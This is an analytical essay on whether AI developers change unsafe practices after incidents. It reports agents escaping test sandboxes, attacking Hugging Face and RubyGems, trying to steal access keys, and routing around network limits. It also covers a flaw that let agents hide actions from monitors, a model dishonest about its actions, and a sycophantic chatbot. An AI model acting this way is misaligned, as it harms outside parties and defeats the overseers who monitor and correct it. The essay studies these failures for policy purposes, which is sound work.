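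They could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI had let the test run on 27 June. The excluded questions matter most for judging whether the default has changed, and the answers to them come almost entirely from OpenAI. The embarrassing admissions in OpenAI's account make it more believable about the past, but they are less help in judging whether the new safeguards work.

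### How far the changes spread

OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor, Anthropic, to start searching its own test records and stop all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days later. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that these tests, too, ran without the monitoring and filters the company uses on public models. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left a connection open. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

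Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described as the third in recent weeks. Irregular, an outside testing company, had run the tests for both Anthropic and Meta, and it traced both cases to the same problem. OpenAI reported an incident involving Irregular the day before Meta did, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Because the developers shared a supplier, they also shared a weakness that none of them had been watching for, and one repair could benefit them all.

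Anthropic changed more than the faulty connection. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic then moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and announced new rules for outside testers.

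Anthropic's explanation also shifted. In July it called the three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By 31 August it also blamed two faults in its models' behaviour, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then it was discussing a further case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, so closing the connection would not have been a complete remedy.

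The spread was uneven, however. Anthropic publicly urged other developers to review their own tests on 30 July, but Google did not disclose its model's May break-ins until September, after a newspaper had asked. At a briefing on 29 September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name one. Chan wasn't presenting a survey of current practice, so his remarks are weak evidence that developers had failed to change since July. They do suggest that the lack of safeguards was not limited to one test at OpenAI.

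### An earlier attack that changed nothing

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, someone uploaded a flood of malicious packages to RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. The service's maintainers stopped accepting new accounts for four days. On 11 September researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the service, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026).

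OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the researchers counted more than 2,000 packages and found that agents had also tried to steal other users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt succeeded, though the researchers could not rule it out. The agents mostly collected harmless documents such as British council papers, so OpenAI's and the researchers' descriptions can both be partly right, but the activity still disrupted RubyGems for four days.

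According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possibilities, both bad: OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it knew about the attack and didn't disclose it.

Harm to an outsider did not change OpenAI's practice in May. A developer can learn from an accident only if someone connects it to the developer's model, and the victims usually cannot do this alone. RubyGems, for example, saw an attack by an unknown party. Hugging Face's case was different because the agents left traces that it and OpenAI could compare, and because OpenAI's investigation reached Hugging Face within a day of its own alert.

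RubyGems was one of many organisations affected. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### A second escape

The new safeguards failed on 20 September. An OpenAI model in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent another company's chatbot at least 20 queries, including one about the capital of France.

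When an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised internet access, a monitor caught it and a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and someone stopped it by hand only after more than two hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. If the alert was in the most serious category, as unauthorised internet access presumably would be, OpenAI missed its 30-minute target.

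Even so, OpenAI had become much better at noticing problems and moderately better at ending them. After the June alert, staff left the test running. On 19 July, they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In September, stopping took somewhat over two hours, and nobody has reported damage to an outsider.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the earlier upgrades had not been enough. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company paused training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models, a broader response than the harm required. It also abandoned training of the model that had escaped.

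During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found several previously unknown ways to do so. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort.

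In October METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, for which they were allowed to examine some of OpenAI's internal protections. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

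The change has lasted for months, with some backsliding in practice but no sign that OpenAI has formally abandoned it. Anthropic warned in a later assessment of its own incidents that monitoring becomes harder as models advance, so OpenAI will have to keep improving the change just to keep it equally effective.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

Incidents in consumer products are usually different, because millions of people can see the fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also validate people's doubts, feed their anger or encourage rash decisions. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

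In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, and the new reward weakened others that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable results.

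Anthropic researchers had already published evidence in 2023 that people, and the systems trained to predict their preferences, sometimes favour a flattering answer over a correct one. OpenAI could have foreseen from this that thumbs-up ratings might encourage flattery, but it did not treat the risk as a reason to block a release until customers complained.

Afterwards OpenAI promised that problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could stop a launch even if the test scores were good. There is some evidence that the promise lasted, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model was not always honest about its actions. Other developers were also taking sycophancy more seriously. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for it and found some in nearly all of them.

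The commercial pressure remained, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some customers missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying users within days. In November, The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. It is harder to keep a model from flattering people who like flattery than to quickly withdraw a model with a fault that customers hate.

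### Protections for minors

Two companies changed their products for minors after teenagers died by suicide and their families sued. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts instead of getting him help.

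| | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Early measures | Warnings about self-harm and a separate model for teenagers, late 2024 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| Broader measure | No open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Automatic estimation of users' ages, January 2026 |

Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A settlement or a lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but the timing suggests the lawsuits influenced the products. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. Character.AI took its strongest measure 21 months after the first death and 13 months after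 Garcia sued, and by then regulators and legislators were also asking questions.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, when a lonely teenager might need them most. The Raines also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of a Google product. If a court accepted that allegation, it would be unusually direct evidence that competition had shortened safety testing.

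These cases also suggest that a rival's accident gives a developer little incentive to change. Garcia's lawsuit was international news in October 2024, and ChatGPT was open to teenagers too, but OpenAI did not offer parental controls until 11 months later, after a family had sued OpenAI itself. Anthropic reacted to the Hugging Face break-in within two days. One difference is that Anthropic could search its records for the same fault and repair it without annoying customers, whereas restricting teenagers means turning away users or asking adults to prove their age.

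The measures improved some behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that 0.15% of its users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, so even a small failure rate could affect many of them. The figure doesn't measure how many were worse off for using ChatGPT.

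It is harder to judge whether such changes last. That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that it would now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had better tools. This could be a sensible move from a crude safeguard to a more precise one, or it could be the first step back towards the old default. Outsiders would need to see the results for vulnerable users to know which, and OpenAI holds most of that information.

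### Microsoft after the worms

Something similar happened with software in 2001. In July, a worm called Code Red, a program that spreads by itself between computers, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server, which Windows 2000 Server installed by default, so many owners did not know they were running it. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier. Another damaging worm, Nimda, followed in September.

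On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". The Windows division then stopped developing new features. About 8,500 people took training, reviewed old code and looked for ways an attacker could use it. Microsoft had planned for a month, but the work took nearly two and delayed the next version of Windows for servers. It cost about $100 million, around 0.4% of the company's annual revenue.

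Microsoft changed its defaults. Windows Server 2003 did not install the web server unless the customer asked for it. According to Lipner and Howard, two of the company's security specialists, Microsoft issued 24 serious security bulletins for the product in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. The Blaster worm spread through Windows in August 2003, but Microsoft did not turn on Windows XP's built-in firewall by default until an update a year later. In 2004 it also made its new security process mandatory for most products. In 2007 it helped found SAFECode, the industry group that later advised programmers on security debt.

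The improvement lasted for years but not indefinitely. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture inadequate and concluded that Microsoft had drifted from the ethos of Gates's memo. In 2024 Microsoft's chief executive told staff to put security first, as Gates had.

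Microsoft's example shows that a company can stop product work for weeks, change its defaults and benefit, without a new law forcing it to. But most of the world's personal computers ran Windows, and customers could not easily leave during a two-month delay. Frontier developers lack that advantage. When OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, for about 25 days in total, Anthropic and Google were selling competing models.

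The worms also hurt Microsoft's own customers, who could threaten to buy something else. Hugging Face and RubyGems had less power over OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents could attack them whether or not they were its customers.

### Incident counts and unseen fixes

Reported AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics. If developers reliably learned from accidents, one might expect the number of accidents to fall. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases mainly from news reports.

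Incident counts are weak evidence of whether AI is becoming safer. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by about 22%. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, and the database can give a fake video the same weight as a death. It also omits incidents that nobody has noticed or reported. The count for 2026 could depend heavily on whether editors record OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations as one incident or as more than 100.

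The case studies have a different problem, since they leave out fixes that companies make quietly. Suppose a company finds 100 risky practices and quietly fixes 90 of them. One of the other ten causes an accident, and the company fixes it. Outsiders see only that last fix, so they think the company acts only after harm, although it made 90 of its 91 fixes before the accident.

Some of those unseen repairs surely exist. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the ways it has seen models cheat on their tasks, and it was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents before July. Developers can also learn from near misses. OpenAI described an internal model that was told to report its results only on the company's messaging system, but got past restrictions and posted them on a public site, according to IT Brief New Zealand. No outsider seems to have been harmed, and the public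 knows about the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The objection is therefore strong against any claim about how often developers wait for harm, but much weaker against claims about what happened in a particular case. Even if OpenAI fixed many other problems in time, its staff saw the alert of 27 June, it had monitors that it wasn't using on the tests, and it extended them only after the break-in.

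Harm also goes unseen. Nobody publicly linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI for four months, and Claude's first break-in went unnoticed for about three. The public record is missing both repairs and accidents, so it isn't obvious which way to correct it.

A fairer test would start with a list of weaknesses that a developer knew about on a given date and track what happened to each. No developer has published such a list. Anthropic's review comes closest, because it covered all 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not anyone had complained. Six of those runs led to a break-in. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had found the open connection before Claude used it, and Anthropic checked only after OpenAI's accident.

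## Whether law and common rules change the default

Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026 because a rival had an accident. A law could give developers a reason to search earlier, either by making them pay for harm or by forbidding risky practices. Developers could also agree among themselves to hold back. Governments and developers tried all three in 2026.

### What liability does to the two-lab game

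In the two-lab game, going fast gains lab A 21 whatever lab B does, and raises the chance of disaster by four percentage points. Suppose the law makes each lab pay an amount L after any disaster. A's expected payoffs become:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 48 − 0.04L | 23 − 0.08L |
| **A is fast** | 69 − 0.08L | 44 − 0.12L |

Going fast now costs A an extra 0.04L, so being careful is the better reply only if 0.04L is more than 21. L must therefore exceed 525, more than five times the prize of 100.

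Whether full compensation makes labs careful depends on how a court divides the bill. Outsiders lose 1,000 in a disaster. If the labs split that equally, each pays 500 and both still go fast. If the lab that caused the disaster pays the whole 1,000, both are careful. A careful lab causes a disaster 2% of the time and a fast one 6%, so going fast adds 40 to a lab's expected bill if it must pay for all the harm it causes. Under the equal split it adds only 20, because the other lab pays half, although the victims receive the same total under both rules.

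Even the better rule would not deter a lab from going fast if victims could prove which lab was responsible only half the time. Going fast would then add 20 to the lab's expected bill, but the lab would gain 21.

A lab also can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause has no financial reason to worry about the excess. Suppose lab A owns 300 apart from its hope of winning the prize. Going fast adds at most 0.04 × 300 = 12 to its expected losses, so it goes fast. It would do the same if the court's award rose from 1,000 to a million.

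Liability law deters a developer less when a disaster would leave it unable to pay its victims. Races make this problem worse because the disaster would also destroy the prize the developer was racing to win. A start-up whose value lies mostly in its chance of winning would then have little left to pay victims with. Google has a large advertising business to lose, so the same law should make it more careful than a start-up.

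### Insurers as regulators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Based on their finances in mid-2025, smaller developers such as Mistral would probably have gone bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors.

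That part of the analysis is already out of date, because $20 billion is about 1% of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. But its shares would probably fall sharply after a disaster, just when it needed to raise the money, and some disasters its own staff worry about would cost far more than $20 billion.

Compulsory insurance could give a developer a reason to be careful even if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose each lab in the game must insure itself for the full 1,000. An insurer that can see how a lab works would charge a careful lab about 20 and a fast one about 60. A lab that speeds up pays 40 more immediately, however little it owns, so it stays careful. An insurer that can't tell the two apart must charge them the same, so a lab pays nothing extra for going fast, a problem economists call moral hazard. Outsiders can then be worse off than with no insurance,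 because a lab with 600 of its own at risk would be careful without insurance and fast with it.

Insurers can limit the problem by inspecting the companies they insure, making certain precautions a condition of cover, leaving part of each loss with the company, or refusing claims after gross negligence. Cristian Trout, who wrote the analysis, expects these methods to help most against catastrophes that hit outsiders, because customers already press companies to prevent smaller product failures. But existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

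Trout doubts that the market will fill this gap on its own. He recommends requiring developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Each member would then lose money through another's carelessness and so have a reason to object to it. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries.

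Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a market, though he says it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win customers, and have sometimes encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders hide information. An AI insurer would also have to set premiums without a history of catastrophic claims. I would therefore treat the proposal as a way to put someone with money at stake inside the developers, but I would not yet rely on the premiums to reflect the danger accurately.

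### Lawsuits over escaped agents

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

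The fines California is seeking from OpenAI could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI has told it of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. Experts thought OpenAI spent at least ten times that on computing power just to investigate the break-in. But a court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. An order to change its operations would probably matter more than the fines.

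A trial could also reveal what managers knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in its published account that an internal alert led it to the agents. A court can order a company to produce the messages that would settle such a question.

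OpenAI introduced the safeguards in August, almost three months before Bonta sued, so his suit did not cause them, though fear of being sued may have contributed. The chatbot cases are better evidence that liability changes products, since OpenAI added parental controls about five weeks after the Raine family sued.

### What the new laws require

A regulator can punish a risky practice before anything goes wrong. In the two-lab game, a fine for going fast works if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds 21. With an even chance of detection, a fine of 43 is enough. Liability has to exceed 525 because a lab pays it only after causing a disaster, and most fast labs never cause one. A lab can also afford the smaller penalty, so the judgment-proof problem mostly disappears. But the regulator has to define the forbidden practice and be able to detect it.

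Three laws now do part of this for frontier developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the models | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish and implement a safety framework, and register with the state |
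| Risks from internal use | Disputed | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the state every three months |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

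For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The two American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Both address internal use, which most older rules ignored. But California's law mainly holds developers to promises they write themselves. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

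New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor and legislators agreed to lower the penalties and exempt companies below a revenue threshold, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. Illinois will go further in one respect by requiring independent audits of developers' compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### How far Europe has enforced its law

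The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. One set covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests.

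Those cases may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a break-in but could not require a monitor during the test that led to it.

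The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to develop ways of checking them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

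A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models still began on schedule, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

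### Looking for a practice that a law changed

SB 53 had been in force for more than four months when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission. The law required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework, but not to have a monitor on every hacking test. OpenAI ran those tests without a monitor until July.

The law might not even have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises reportable incidents as those involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in injured nobody and caused no reported loss on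 that scale, so the duty to report it may depend on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception.

The clearest new practice is in California, where large developers must send the state a summary of internal risks every three months. Outsiders cannot read these summaries, though from 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual reports on the incidents reported to it. In Europe, where labelling AI-generated content became a legal duty in August, more than 180 organisations have signed a code on it. I know of no public case, including these two, in which a law made a frontier developer add a monitor or lengthen a safety test.

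It is early to judge these laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to assess it (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). New York's law had not yet taken effect in early December. But the summer's break-ins happened while developers already had disclosure duties, so disclosure alone evidently did not remove the unsafe default.

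### Cars before and after 1966

A common rule did change the default for American cars. In the 1950s carmakers sold most safety equipment as an optional extra. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards for its 1956 models, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. The evidence for that conclusion was weak, because the cars differed in many other ways.

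In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set standards for every new car. From 1968 the standards required seat belts, steering columns that gave way in a crash, and brakes with a backup system. A carmaker no longer had to worry that a rival would undercut it by leaving these features out.

Deaths per 100 million miles driven rose from 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966, then fell to about 3.3 by 1976. The law doesn't account for the whole fall, since roads were improving and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people had cancelled out the benefit of the standards by driving less carefully, but later evidence suggests the standards did save lives. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved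 about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

Most drivers did not wear the seat belts in their cars until states began to require it in 1984. Airbags took much longer to become standard. Regulators started work on a rule for automatic crash protection around 1970, but after years of industry opposition and litigation, airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models.

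Regulators can easily check whether a car has a seat belt, but nobody could yet write an equally clear standard for whether a model hides its intentions. However, some of what went wrong in July 2026 would have been easier to check for. An inspector could check whether a monitor was running during a hacking test, and whether its alerts reached someone required to stop the test.

### The White House accord

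On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
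- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, so a developer could pick a lenient evaluator and still comply.

In the basic two-lab game, such a promise changes nothing, because a lab still gains 21 by breaking it. A public promise could do more where developers race only because they expect others to, since it might change that expectation. That effect would last only if rivals could find out when someone cheats, but the accord sends the auditors' reports to the company's own board. Gan expected the accord to do little to slow development, because developers could comply fully and still move as fast as they like.

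The signatories disagreed about how much the accord settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Congress could have added penalties. On 24 September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests 22 days after the alert of 27 June. If the board had treated those 22 days as one violation, the maximum fine would have been $5.5 million. By 1 October a Republican objection had blocked Warner's bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Separate talks between the parties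 had also stalled by the day of the accord.

### Shared limits on capability

Some proposals would limit capability directly. In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* discussed slowing down. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may surpass human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under their proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

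A limit like this needs a measurement that rivals can trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text.

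Still, Anthropic published its figures even though the accord does not require it to. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this kind of openness, so regularly publishing a better measure could be worthwhile even before anyone agrees on a limit.

### What developers ask for and what they lobby for

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their companies' positions on AI laws have been less consistent.

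According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a broader Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Musk supported it. That bill originally included outside audits, which SB 53 left out. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but would have preferred a federal law. Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Californian law on disclosing training data and Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*.

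Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Bores opposed the companies in some of these fights, so his account needs checking against their submissions. If he is right, OpenAI spent much of the same period fighting a requirement in the states that it accepted voluntarily in the White House accord.

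The race models explain only part of this. They predict that a developer will want a rule that also binds its rivals, and a state law covering every large developer is close to such a rule. A developer might still oppose audits because they could expose its secrets, or object to following different rules in each state. It might also support regulation in general more than it supports any specific regulation.

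A company risks little by calling for a slowdown when no bill has been written. Supporting a law that would force it to change its current practices is much better evidence that it is sincere. Anthropic's support for SB 53 only partly meets that standard, because the company already published a safety framework, which the law requires.

### Whether rules protect the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. American developers began calling for a slower pace as cheaper Chinese models were catching up. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the researcher Kristy Loke calls the timing suspicious, though she also thinks the companies' safety worries are genuine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

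The details of a law determine how much it helps the leaders. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but only 0.02% from one earning $50 billion. California and New York spare the smallest companies their most expensive duties, which apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A law could instead strictly require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model. OpenAI could meet that requirement for a model that runs on its own computers, but no developer could meet it for a model that people have already downloaded. The requirement might be justified, but it might also remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors.

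A limit that the leading companies negotiate privately deserves the most suspicion, because it could protect their profits as well as the public. It might also break competition law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A government could avoid both problems by setting the limit itself and letting smaller companies and outside experts comment on it.

### The case for waiting

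Opponents of early rules argue that lawmakers don't yet know what to require. On 16 September 2026 Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI install a kill switch. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the dangers first, but the bill's sponsor, John Kennedy, replied that another study could mean more delay.

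Recent experience supports Paul's claim that early rules fit badly, but so far they have mostly been too narrow rather than too broad. Lawmakers wrote the EU Act and SB 53 before any model had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and both laws are too narrow to handle that event well. This is an argument for rules that regulators can update quickly, as they could with car standards. It also suggests that studying the problem for longer would not have revealed every gap.

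Rules can also take time away from useful work. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, argued that SB 53 would make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of addressing demonstrated harms. That objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Warner, by contrast, thinks a rival Senate bill focuses too much on reporting incidents after they happen (The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*).

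The most influential objection in Washington concerns China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." This is a serious argument against limiting the capability of only American companies' models, since a developer outside the rule could take the lead. The argument is much weaker against requiring monitors during hacking tests. OpenAI adopted that precaution voluntarily, despite the extra computing power it needs, and was still releasing some of the world's most capable models three months later.
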